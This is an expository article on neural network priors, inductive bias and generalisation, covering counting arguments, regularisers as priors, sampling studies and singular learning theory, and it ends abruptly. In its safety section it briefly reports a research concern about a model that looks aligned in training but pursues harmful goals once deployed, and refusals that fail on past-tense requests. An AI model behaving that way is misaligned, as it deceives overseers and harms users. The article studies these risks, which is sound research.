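# Neural network priors and safe generalisation

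## Why training data do not settle what a network does elsewhere

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training gradually changes the weights until the function's outputs agree with a set of examples. The examples constrain the function's outputs only at the inputs they contain, and usually a great many functions fit all the examples but differ on other inputs. The function that training produces depends on the network's prior, a weighting over possible functions. The prior comes from the network's architecture, its random starting weights and any earlier training. In a broader sense of the term, it also comes from the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights. AI safety researchers care about priors because a system can behave well on every training example and every test, and still do something harmful on an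 input that nobody tried.

### The modulo-19 example

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give a small finite example in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. It uses the integers from 0 to 18 with arithmetic modulo 19, so counting past 18 wraps round to 0. Someone observes an unknown function at three points, finds $f(4)=4$, $f(8)=8$ and $f(11)=11$, and has to predict $f(0)$.

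Most people would guess 0, because $f(x)=x$ fits. But so does

$$f(x) = x^3 - 4x^2 - 6x + 9 \pmod{19}.$$

Modulo 19, the cubic minus $x$ equals $(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$. This product is zero at each observed point, so the cubic matches all three observations. At 0 the cubic gives 9.

These two functions are among $19^{16}$ (about 288 quintillion) that fit the data, because the observations fix three of the nineteen values and leave nineteen choices for each of the other sixteen. At the input 0, exactly $19^{15}$ of them give 0, the same number give 9, and so on for every other value. In general, with $n$ possible inputs, $k$ possible outputs and $m$ observations, $k^{n-m}$ functions fit, and at any unobserved input $k^{n-m-1}$ of them give each possible output. Learning theorists call results of this kind "no free lunch" theorems. Whatever rule a learner uses to predict the output at an unobserved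 input, the prediction is correct for one in $k$ of the functions that fit, so averaged over all of them the rule does no better than a random guess.

Learning theory gives a reason to choose a small class of candidate functions, but it doesn't justify choosing the straight lines and dismissing the cubic as contrived. A small class is less likely than a large one to fit a few points by accident, and there are only 361 straight lines modulo 19, against 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less. But there are also 361 polynomials of the form $x^3 - 4x^2 + a_1x + a_0$, and the cubic is one of them. Someone who started from that class would have just as good a guarantee against accidental fits. Preferring low degree is not a safe general rule either, because low-degree polynomials are very poor at representing a function as simple as "round down to the nearest ten".

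Experience with earlier problems does not by itself help. A series of problems can be treated as one function from a problem's number to its solution, and the same count then applies to the next problem. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy version of evolution. Each creature computes a fixed function, and each day only the creatures that return that day's input unchanged survive. After the inputs 4, 8 and 11, every survivor is right on those three. But if the original population was an even sample of all functions, the survival rate on day four is no better than chance.

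Learning is still possible. Almost all of the 288 quintillion functions are patternless tables, and a learner can treat each of them as less likely than $f(x)=x$. The count shows only that the reason for doing so must come from something other than the observations.

### Prior, posterior and the related terms

A *prior* is a weighting of possible functions (or hypotheses) before the data at hand come in. The *posterior* is the weighting after updating on them by Bayes's rule, which multiplies each hypothesis's prior weight by the probability it gave the data and then rescales. Suppose a learner gives $f(x)=x$ ten thousand times the prior weight of the cubic. Both predict the three observations perfectly, so the odds remain ten thousand to one, and the learner's preference for $f(0)=0$ over $f(0)=9$ comes entirely from the prior. With an even prior over all the functions, the posterior still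 gives each possible value of $f(0)$ a probability of 1/19.

*Inductive bias* is the looser term. It means whatever makes a learner choose one function over others that fit the data equally well. For example, always fitting the polynomial of lowest degree is an inductive bias, though it involves no probabilities.

*In-distribution* generalisation means doing well on new inputs from the same distribution as the training inputs, and *out-of-distribution* generalisation means doing well on inputs from a different one. For a classifier trained on daytime photographs, new daytime photographs test the first and night-time photographs test the second. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) points out that the usual training objective by definition leaves out-of-distribution performance undetermined, because it estimates error only on data from the training distribution. Features that are informative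 in that distribution may be useless or misleading in another.

The *description length* of a function is the number of bits needed to specify it in a given language. Writing out all nineteen values of a function modulo 19 takes about 81 bits, while the two coefficients of a straight line take about 8.5. These lengths depend heavily on the language. In a language that takes the terms $x^3-4x^2$ for granted, a cubic that begins with them also needs only about 8.5 bits, for its remaining two coefficients. Any prior amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some language, because one can always build a code that gives a hypothesis of probability $p$ a length of about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. The instruction "prefer simple functions" is therefore incomplete until a language is specified, and it is hard to say why one sense of simplicity should be preferred over another.

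A *universal prior* is a prior $P$ such that, for every computable prior $Q$, there is a constant $c>0$ with $P(x) > c\,Q(x)$ for all data $x$. A predictor's loss is the logarithm of one over the probability it gave to what happened. If $c$ is 1/1024, then $P$'s total loss exceeds $Q$'s by at most 10 bits, however much data there is. One way to get such a guarantee is to mix predictors. If a mixture gives a predictor the weight $w$, the mixture's loss exceeds that predictor's by at most $\log(1/w)$. But $c$ depends on $Q$ and may be tiny, so two universal priors can make very different predictions while data are scarce.

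*Solomonoff induction* is Bayesian prediction over all computer programs. Each extra bit of length halves a program's initial weight, so a program ten bits shorter than another starts with 1,024 times its weight. No computer can do this exactly, because it would require solving the halting problem (deciding in general whether a program ever stops). Theorists use it as an ideal of learning with unlimited computation.

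Finally, the *KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution departs from another:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

In base 2, $D(P\|Q)$ is the average number of extra bits needed to encode data from $P$ with a code designed for $Q$. It is not symmetric: if $P$ is a fair coin and $Q$ a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, $D(P\|Q)$ is about 0.74 bits and $D(Q\|P)$ about 0.53. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used this measure to compare language models that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a training run. The models first grew sharply more alike, then sharply less alike, then slowly more alike again, though the smaller models never completed that last step.

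### Penalties as priors

Engineers have long expressed a preference among functions that fit the data by adding a *regulariser* to the training objective, a term that penalises some solutions independently of how well they fit. This is mathematically equivalent to choosing a prior over weights.

Write $w$ for the weights and $D$ for the data. Bayes's rule gives $p(w\mid D) \propto p(D\mid w)\,p(w)$. Taking negative logarithms,

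$$-\log p(w\mid D) = -\log p(D\mid w) \;-\; \log p(w) \;+\; \text{constant}.$$

The first term on the right is the ordinary training loss, which is squared error if the noise in the data is Gaussian and cross-entropy for classification. The second term is the penalty. So the weights that minimise loss plus penalty also maximise log-likelihood plus log prior. Statisticians call these weights the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, estimate. Conversely, a penalty $R(w)$ corresponds to a prior proportional to $e^{-R(w)}$, provided that this expression has a finite integral.

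Now suppose that the prior makes every weight an independent Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2$, and that the noise in the data has variance $\sigma_\epsilon^2$. Multiply through by $2\sigma_\epsilon^2$, drop the constants, and the quantity to minimise is

$$\sum_i \big(y_i - f_w(x_i)\big)^2 + \frac{\sigma_\epsilon^2}{\sigma_w^2}\,\|w\|^2.$$

This is squared error with *weight decay*, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) interprets the ratio of variances as the strength of the penalty, which increases with noisier data or a firmer belief that weights are small. A different prior gives a different penalty. A Laplace prior, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, penalises the absolute values of the weights, as *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015) notes. The Gaussian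 prior remains the textbook interpretation of weight decay, which *Gaussian Neural Networks* (2026) describes as a strong default in current practice.

This is a prior over *weights*, but generalisation depends on the prior over *functions* that it induces, which can look quite different. *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level* (2018) derives what Gaussian weights imply for the outputs of individual units. The implied penalty is roughly on the square of those outputs in the first layer, on their absolute value in the second, and on smaller and smaller powers of the absolute value in deeper layers. A preference that looks bland when stated for weights therefore becomes a different and more specific preference about what the units compute. To find out which functions the prior favours, researchers have to draw weights at random and measure the resulting functions.

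### What no penalty expresses

The equivalence covers what the training objective rewards, but not the path the optimiser takes. Where many settings of the weights reach the same loss, that path determines which setting training produces.

In linear regression with more weights than examples, infinitely many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent starting from zero ends at the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. A vanishingly small amount of weight decay would produce the same solution, even though the loss here includes no explicit penalty. One might hope to find a similar implicit penalty for every network.

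Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, proved that the hope fails for a network of a single neuron. Their neuron is a ReLU, which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs when the sum is positive and zero otherwise. They train it on three examples, $(3,-1,0)$, $(4,2,0)$ and $(0,\gamma,\gamma)$, with targets 16, 18 and 0. The first two examples force the first two weights to be 5 and −1. Many values of the third weight then give the required output of 0 on the third example, and the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights sets it to 0. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps instead leaves the third weight between −0.045 and −0.035 when $\gamma=1$, and between −0.22 and −0.2 when $\gamma=5$.

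Changing $\gamma$ from 1 to 5 does not affect which weights fit the data, but it changes where training stops. A penalty that depends only on the weights cannot explain this unless it has the same value at both stopping points. Vardi and Shamir extend the argument to show that any such penalty must be the same for all nonzero weights, so it expresses no preference among them. They also show that the size of the final weight vector is at most twice the smallest possible. This bound is enough for some standard guarantees about data from the training distribution, but it still allows many different behaviours on other data. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) calls the understanding of such preferences in nonlinear networks "very limited" for regression losses.

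The equivalence is even less exact for commonly used optimisers such as Adam, which rescales the step for each weight according to the history of that weight's gradients. Its variant AdamW applies weight decay separately from that rescaling, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, so AdamW does not simply minimise loss plus a Gaussian penalty. The monograph adds that doubling the weights going into a ReLU unit and halving those coming out leaves the function unchanged, but may change how an adaptive optimiser behaves afterwards. A claim about an optimiser's bias is therefore incomplete without a description of how the network represents its functions.

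Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026), in *Same Error, Different Function*, trained four kinds of network to forecast the volatility of S&P 500 stocks, each with three optimisers. In the most careful version of the experiment, the optimisers started from identical weights and saw the data in the same order. In eleven of twelve comparisons, forecasts differed 1.3 to 7.8 times more between optimisers than between repeated runs of either one. The disagreement was 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of the errors differed by less than 0.7%. Some of the gap between optimisers may come from weight decay, because the team tuned it separately for each pairing of network and optimiser. Stock volatility is also noisy enough that plain linear regression did about as well as the networks, which means the data left an unusually wide choice of functions that fit about equally well.

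Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, want engineers to exploit the optimiser's influence on which solution a network learns. They cite earlier work showing that this influence is hard to reproduce with an explicit loss term that ignores the gradients. They also trained a small network on three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit task, one after another. With Shampoo, an optimiser that takes account of how weights interact, the network forgot less of the earlier tasks than with AdamW or plain stochastic gradient descent, and its internal representations took up fewer dimensions. They describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a method.

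### Why this bears on safety

Deployed systems also meet inputs unlike those they were trained on, so an ordinary held-out test can miss a bad choice of function. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), argues that inductive biases therefore govern how a model acts in deployment more than training loss does. The worst case it lists is a model that looks just like an aligned one throughout training but pursues harmful goals once deployed.

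Milder cases have been documented for years. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, on the same data to judge whether one sentence implies another. On the standard test, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They then tested the copies on pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, a difference that the standard test scores did not reveal.

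D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found the same pattern in production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. They distinguish it from the more familiar problem of a model learning a misleading pattern that is present in its data. If a skin-cancer classifier relies on the surgical ink around suspicious lesions, for example, every classifier trained on the same data should share the defect. In an *underspecified* system, models that differ only in their random seed get equal scores on held-out data but fail differently under stress, because the data contained too little information to distinguish a good model from a bad one.

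BERT is tiny by present standards, and Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger models come back into agreement faster late in training, so scale may reduce the differences between models. But their measure averages over all tokens (the word fragments that language models predict), and agreement was weaker on rare tokens and content words. Models can therefore differ little on average but greatly on an unusual input. They may also agree on a wrong answer.

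Recent systems provide similar evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that benchmark scores do not reliably predict behaviour in real use, and that testing before release cannot anticipate every way of failing. It cites a medical study covering more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. It also mentions that the refusals models learn in safety training can fail to extend to harmful requests put into the past tense.

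D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests for each behaviour that matters, and these help with the behaviours that somebody thought to test. But tests have the same limit as training data. In the modulo-19 example, a fourth observation eliminates eighteen out of every nineteen remaining functions but does not narrow the possible outputs for any untested input. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) conclude in *You Are What You Eat* that testing alone cannot assure the safety of widely used general systems. They add that most current methods for making models do what people intend work by shaping the training data, and so have the same limitation. They acknowledge the view that a deeper account of generalisation may be unnecessary or out of reach, but think it imprudent to count on doing without one.

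### Whether a prior is right, and whether anyone can change it

These two questions need different evidence, though they are easy to confuse. A prior is right, roughly, if the functions it favours are the ones that hold on the inputs that matter. In the small example, a learner that favours $f(x)=x$ has the right prior if the unknown function is $f(x)=x$, regardless of how the learner came to favour it. Judging this for a real system requires an account of what the world is like and what people want from the system in situations that nobody has labelled.

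Changing a prior is an engineering problem, separate from knowing which changes would be improvements. Someone may know that a network leans towards the cubic but be unable to change this, because the lean comes from the optimiser and no penalty reproduces it. Or there may be an easy way to change the prior while nobody can say which direction is better. Encouragingly, D'Amour and colleagues observe that pushing a model towards better inductive biases need not reduce its accuracy on ordinary held-out data. When many functions perform equally well on those data, a model can switch from one to another without losing accuracy.

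## The neural network prior and how it is measured

Researchers measure a network's prior by drawing the weights at random many times and counting how often the network computes each function. For a small enough network, they can list every setting of the weights and calculate the prior exactly.

### The parameter-function map

Each setting of a network's weights computes one function. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, call this correspondence the *parameter-function map*. If the parameters $\theta$ come from a distribution $p(\theta)$, typically the one used to initialise the network, the prior probability of a function $f$ is

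$$P(f)=\int \mathbf{1}[f_\theta=f]\;p(\theta)\,d\theta,$$

where the indicator is 1 if the network with parameters $\theta$ computes $f$, and 0 otherwise. So $P(f)$ is the fraction of random networks that compute $f$. Many settings compute the same function (swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes nothing, for example), and some functions have far more settings than others. An even spread over weights can therefore give a very uneven spread over functions.

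A single unit with two binary inputs is small enough to work out in full. It outputs 1 when $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b$ exceeds 0, and 0 otherwise. If each of $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, there are 27 possible settings, and each produces one of the 16 possible functions of two binary inputs.

| Function | Settings | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 12 | 44.4% |
| Always 1 | 4 | 14.8% |
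| Each of 11 others, including AND, OR and "copy $x_1$" | 1 | 3.7% |
| XOR, its negation, and NAND | 0 | 0% |

More than half of the settings compute a constant. For example, in the nine settings with $b=-1$, the sum exceeds 0 only if both weights are 1 and both inputs are on, so one setting computes AND and the other eight always give 0.

No choice of weights lets this unit compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is on. XOR would require $b\le 0$, $w_1+b>0$ and $w_2+b>0$. Adding the last two gives $w_1+w_2+b>-b\ge 0$, so the unit would fire when both inputs are on, where XOR is 0. The unit can compute NAND, for example with $w_1=w_2=-1$ and $b=2$, but NAND has probability zero here only because the chosen distribution excludes a bias of 2. A prior over functions therefore depends on the distribution of the weights as well as on the architecture.

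Now suppose the training data have an output of 0 for the inputs (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). Thirteen settings fit the data, of which twelve always give 0 and one computes AND. A random network that fits the data therefore gives 0 at the unseen input (1,1) with probability 12/13, or about 92%. If all sixteen functions had equal weight, the probability would be 50%.

### Networks with seven inputs

Valle Pérez and colleagues did the same count by sampling. Their network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are $2^{128}$ possible functions, about $3\times10^{38}$. They sampled up to ten billion settings of the weights and recorded the function each one computed.

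A few functions made up much of the sample. The function of rank $r$ had a probability close to $1/(r\ln 2^{128})$, so the most common function had a probability of about 1%. If that formula holds at every rank, probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. The sample covered only about ten of these directly, and the rest is extrapolation. Switching between Gaussian and uniform weight distributions, or changing their variance, made little difference.

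To see which functions were common, they wrote each one as a string of its 128 outputs and computed the string's Lempel-Ziv complexity. Roughly, this measure cuts a string into pieces that have not occurred earlier in it and counts them, so repetitive strings score low. They used it in place of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the string, which no algorithm can compute in general. All the high-probability functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. A function's probability was also related to other complexity measures, such as the length of the shortest Boolean expression for it, though some functions were simple by one measure and not by another.

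There is a theoretical reason to expect this. Any prior can be turned into a code that gives probable functions short descriptions, and here anyone who knows the architecture can decode it. If the architecture itself takes few bits to describe, a common function must have a short description. This leads to a bound of the form

$$P(f)\le 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

where $K(f)$ is the approximate complexity and $a$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on $f$. The bound has limits. It implies that common functions are simple, but a simple function may still be rare. Nor does it prove that a network has any bias at all, since a network that computed all $2^{128}$ functions equally often would satisfy it too. The evidence that the bias exists and is strong comes from the sampling.

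### Weakening the bias

A correlation between the prior and good generalisation could have some other cause. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) tests this by changing the strength of the bias while keeping the architecture the same. This is hardly possible with ReLU networks, so the paper uses networks of tanh units, which squash their input smoothly to between −1 and 1. As the standard deviation $\sigma_w$ of the random weights increases, such a network enters a *chaotic regime*, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. Similar inputs then tend to get unrelated outputs, and complex functions become more common.

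The team used ten layers of 40 units, the same seven binary inputs, and values of $\sigma_w$ from 1 to 8. At $\sigma_w=1$ the prior was close to that of a ReLU network, with $P(f)$ falling roughly as $2^{-K(f)}$. At $\sigma_w=8$ the bias was weaker, but they still estimated that the simplest functions were about $10^{25}$ times more probable than the average function.

They then trained networks to fit 64 of the 128 inputs perfectly and tested them on the other 64, with 1,000 random starts for each target function. On simple targets, the $\sigma_w=8$ networks did much worse than the $\sigma_w=1$ networks. The $\sigma_w=8$ networks usually found functions more complex than the target, while the $\sigma_w=1$ networks usually found simpler ones. On very complex targets, both kinds did badly. A learner that chose uniformly at random from the $2^{64}$ functions that fit did no better than chance,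 as expected from the counting argument for modulo-19 functions.

A factor of $10^{25}$ isn't enough because the number of functions of complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. If each has probability proportional to $2^{-\alpha K}$, their combined probability is proportional to $2^{(1-\alpha)K}$. With $\alpha=1$ the two effects cancel, and a random network is about as likely to be simple as complex. With $\alpha=0.8$, functions of complexity 120 together have $2^{20}$, or about a million, times the probability of functions of complexity 20, even though each simple function is still far more probable than each complex one. Good generalisation on simple targets therefore needs $\alpha$ close to 1. Mingard and colleagues could not make the bias much stronger, and they point out that a stronger one would make complex functions hard to learn.

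The measured prior also predicted the complexities of the functions that networks learned in training. For each complexity, the prediction was the prior probability multiplied by the chance that a function of that complexity would fit $m$ training examples, calculated using the few functions with the lowest error. The predictions closely matched the results of training for several targets and training-set sizes.

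In larger networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), a larger $\sigma_w$ again gave more complex random functions and worse test accuracy. There are too many of those functions to count, so the team could not repeat the calculation that predicted the outcome of training for these networks.

The form $2^{-K}$ resembles the weighting in Solomonoff induction. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) lists this work among several recent attempts to use that theory to understand deep learning. The resemblance is loose, since the experiments measured how repetitive 128-bit strings were, whereas Solomonoff's weighting applies to all computer programs. Mingard and colleagues offer the link only as a direction to explore.

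### Does training follow the prior?

Engineers train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a small batch of examples, or with a variant such as Adam. The *volume hypothesis* is the claim that networks trained this way behave like networks found by drawing random weights until one fits the data, because solutions that generalise well fill most of the available volume of weight space. The optimiser would then matter mainly because it quickly finds what random search would eventually find.

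Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the two procedures on real data. In the main experiment, networks learned to tell odd from even handwritten digits, with 10,000 training images and 100 test images. Two networks counted as computing the same function if they gave the same answers on all 100 test images, which leaves $2^{100}$ possible functions. The team trained a network a million times from different starting weights and counted how often each function appeared. As the layers of a random network become very wide, its outputs on any set of inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution (a *Gaussian process*), so the team approximated the random networks by sampling directly from the Gaussian process's posterior.

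The two distributions agreed closely. The same few tens of functions, out of about $10^{30}$, accounted for 90% of the probability under both procedures. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. The team found similar agreement with other optimisers, with convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, and with film reviews. Adding a standard pooling layer to a convolutional network raised the probability of its most accurate function under both procedures, so at least some of that layer's benefit is present before training.

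The agreement isn't perfect. The functions that both procedures found made up 99.96% of the probability for the Gaussian process but 97.7% for SGD, so about one training run in 43 ended at a function that a million random draws had not produced. The experiment also compares trained networks of finite width with an idealised network of infinite width. It identifies functions only by their outputs on 100 test images from the training distribution, so two networks that count as the same function could still differ on other inputs.

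Later researchers did not use the Gaussian shortcut and got conflicting results, which Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko review in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026). Peleg and Hein (2024) drew random weights until the network fitted the training data, a method called "guess and check", and the resulting networks generalised worse than those trained with SGD. But guess and check quickly becomes impractical as the training set grows, so they could use at most 32 examples. Yang and colleagues (2026) used methods from molecular simulation to estimate the volumes on larger datasets, and found that typical solutions generalised as well as SGD's or better in many of their models.

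Pakman and colleagues looked at the sizes in between. They restricted the weights to −1 and 1 and used an algorithm from statistical physics to estimate how many settings had each combination of training and test accuracy. The algorithm changes a few weights at a time and increasingly avoids combinations that it has already visited often. How strongly it must avoid a combination shows how many settings share it. Even so, one run took 645 hours. These are the results for their basic network of about 76,000 weights, where gradient descent uses all the training examples at every step:

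| Dataset | Training examples | Accuracy of a typical random network that fits | Accuracy after gradient descent | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

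Guessing among the ten classes would score 10%. With 600 digits, architecture and data alone account for 65 percentage points above chance, and gradient descent adds 13.5. With 30 digits, architecture and data account for only 18.5 points, and gradient descent adds 30.2. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias matters most when data are scarce, which would explain why the earlier studies disagreed.

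This is a reasonable reading, but the gap never closes in their experiments, and whether it shrinks depends partly on how one measures it. On MNIST, the random network makes 1.7 times as many errors as the trained one at 30 examples and 2.2 times as many at 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio falls from about 1.7 to 1.4. With only 600 examples and weights of ±1, it's hard to say where either trend leads.

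### Why random networks can generalise at all

A short argument shows how a random network can generalise despite having far more weights than examples. Pakman and colleagues trace it to Berchenko (2024) and to Buzaglo and colleagues (2024). Suppose that the prior gives the true function a probability $p$, and call a function bad if it errs on more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs. A bad function fits $n$ independent examples with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^n\le e^{-\epsilon n}$. On average, then, the bad functions that survive have a total prior probability of at most $e^{-\epsilon n}$. The true function always survives, so the survivors together have at least $p$. The chance that a random survivor is bad is therefore at most

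$$\frac{e^{-\epsilon n}}{p}.$$

For $p=2^{-100}$ and $\epsilon=5\%$, about 1,480 examples bring this down to 1%. The formula doesn't include the number of weights, which matters only through its effect on $p$.

Buzaglo and colleagues showed that $p$ can be much larger than a count of the weights suggests. Suppose a narrow network, $w$ units wide, computes the true function, and the network in use has $D$ layers of $W$ units. To reproduce the narrow network inside the wide one, only the weights into $w$ units of each layer need to be fixed, with those from the spare units set to zero. The weights into the spare units can take any value. This fixes about $wWD$ weights out of $W^2D$. With $w=5$, $W=100$ and $D=10$, that is 5,000 weights out of 100,000. If each weight has three possible values, the formula above gives roughly 110,000 examples instead of 2.2 million.

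This argument relies on weights that take only a few values, because a continuous weight has zero probability of being exactly right. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extend it to ReLU networks with continuous weights. They let each fixed weight vary within a small interval and bound the effect on the output. These errors can build up from layer to layer, so the depth $d$ of the small network enters the result. For a network drawn evenly from all those that fit $n$ noiseless examples, the error rate is at most of order

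$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors and the numbers of inputs and outputs. They also prove a version for data in which an adversary has altered some labels, with a weaker guarantee the more labels are altered.

Since the weights here are drawn uniformly at random, the optimiser plays no role, and the result isolates the effect of architecture. The condition is sufficient but demanding. For a small network with $w=10$ and $d=3$ inside a larger one with $W=1{,}000$ and $D=10$, the expression falls below 1 only after 300,000 examples, even ignoring the constants. The result also covers only new inputs from the training distribution, so it doesn't show how the network behaves on other inputs.

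### What the optimiser changes

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) asked how much a network's initialization still affects it after training. They trained ResNets, a standard family of image networks, on CIFAR-10. They varied the scale of the initial weights from 0.1 to 2.5, much as Mingard and colleagues had varied $\sigma_w$, and measured how much the final test accuracy depended on that scale.

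With SGD, a low learning rate (small steps) and batches of 128 images, accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest starting scale to 58.6% at the largest, although every network fitted at least 99.5% of its training data. Training for 5,000 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 300 barely changed this difference. With Adam, accuracy varied by 4.3 points across starting scales. With a well-tuned standard recipe for SGD, which included larger steps and weight decay, the spread was 0.0 points and accuracy was 94.2%, the best in the study.

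A model with two weights shows why the training recipe matters. Let the output be $abx$ and the loss $(abx-y)^2$. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps changes $a$ at a rate proportional to $b$, and $b$ at a rate proportional to $a$, with the same factor in both cases. So $a^2$ and $b^2$ change equally fast, and $a^2-b^2$ keeps its starting value. Weight decay pulls both weights toward zero and makes this difference shrink exponentially. Larger steps, random batches and Adam's rescaling also change the difference.

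Das and colleagues use this to estimate how long a network takes to lose its dependence on the starting scale. For learning rate $\eta_k$ at step $k$, batch size $b$ and weight decay $\lambda_{\text{wd}}$, the relevant totals are

$$\frac1b\sum_k\eta_k^2\ \text{ for SGD},\qquad \lambda_{\text{wd}}\sum_k\eta_k\ \text{ for weight decay},\qquad \sum_k\eta_k\ \text{ for Adam}.$$

In their low-rate SGD runs, the first total was about 0.0007 after 300 epochs and 0.012 after 5,000, which fits the lack of any change. When they raised the weight-decay total from about 0.9 to 4.7, the spread fell from 17.4 points to less than one. They treat the formulas as a guide because the proofs cover only much simpler networks.

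They conclude that the Occam's razor that matters in practice comes from training, and that the one present at initialisation has little to do with it. This complicates the chaotic-regime experiments, because a larger $\sigma_w$ gives SGD a different starting point as well as a different prior, and the resulting handicap may depend on the training recipe. (Mingard and colleagues did find broadly the same behaviour with other optimisers on the Boolean task.)

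But the conclusion is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. The starting scale is one feature of the prior, and the networks in each comparison had the same architecture. These ResNets also use batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. Multiplying all the weights of a normalised layer by ten leaves its output almost unchanged but makes each training step of a given size relatively smaller. The experiment may therefore have varied the effective learning rate more than the prior over functions. The experiment does show that the prior of a random network can't by itself predict what training will produce.

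### Singular learning theory

The comparison so far has been between functions that fit the data exactly. Real data are noisy, and a solution that fits slightly worse may occupy a much larger volume of parameter space. The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed *singular learning theory*, which describes how a Bayesian posterior balances fit against volume.

Let $L(\theta)$ be the average loss per example and $\theta^*$ a solution at a local minimum. Consider all the nearby weights whose loss exceeds $L(\theta^*)$ by less than $\epsilon$. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as

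$$V(\epsilon)\propto\epsilon^{\lambda}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the *learning coefficient*. Halving the tolerance $\epsilon$ shrinks the volume by a factor of $2^\lambda$, so each halving requires $\lambda$ more bits of precision in the weights.

For a bowl-shaped minimum such as $L=u^2+v^2$, the low-loss region is a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda=1$. A bowl in $k$ dimensions has $\lambda=k/2$. Neural networks often have minima of other shapes. With $L=u^2v^2$, the loss is zero along both axes and the low-loss region is a cross. Its area within the square where $u$ and $v$ lie between −1 and 1 is $4\sqrt\epsilon\,(1+\ln(1/\sqrt\epsilon))$, which gives $\lambda=1/2$ apart from the logarithm. At $\epsilon=0.0001$, the disc has an area of about 0.0003 and the cross about 0.22. Both models have two parameters, but the second's low-loss region is about 700 times larger, so the number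 of parameters is a poor guide to how complex a solution is.

The posterior gives each setting of the weights a density proportional to its prior density times $e^{-nL(\theta)}$. With $n$ examples, settings whose loss is within about $1/n$ of the minimum keep most of their weight, and their volume is about $n^{-\lambda}$. The region around $\theta^*$ thus has a total weight of roughly $e^{-nL(\theta^*)}n^{-\lambda}$. Taking the negative logarithm gives

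$$F\approx nL(\theta^*)+\lambda\log n,$$

known as the *free energy*, and the posterior concentrates on the region where it is lowest. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) had already pointed out that a posterior sample lands near a given minimum with probability proportional to the Bayesian evidence for that minimum.

The two terms grow at different rates, so the preferred solution can change as data accumulate. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.25 and $\lambda=2$, while solution B has a loss of 0.20 and $\lambda=12$.

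| Examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.2 | 75.3 | A |
| 1,457 | 378.8 | 378.8 | Neither |
| 10,000 | 2,518.4 | 2,110.5 | B |

At 100 examples the odds are about $e^{41}$ to 1 for A, although B fits better. By 10,000 examples, B wins overwhelmingly.

If both solutions had the same training loss, there would be no such switch. The odds for A would be $n^{10}$, so more data of the same kind would strengthen the preference for A even if B were the solution people wanted.

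### Skalse's criticism and the replies

Joar Skalse, who co-wrote the comparison between SGD and random sampling, argued in the essay *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise. It describes which solutions a posterior favours for a given parameter-function map, but it does not show, as an explanation must, that the maps of real networks favour functions that are simple in the right sense and match the world.

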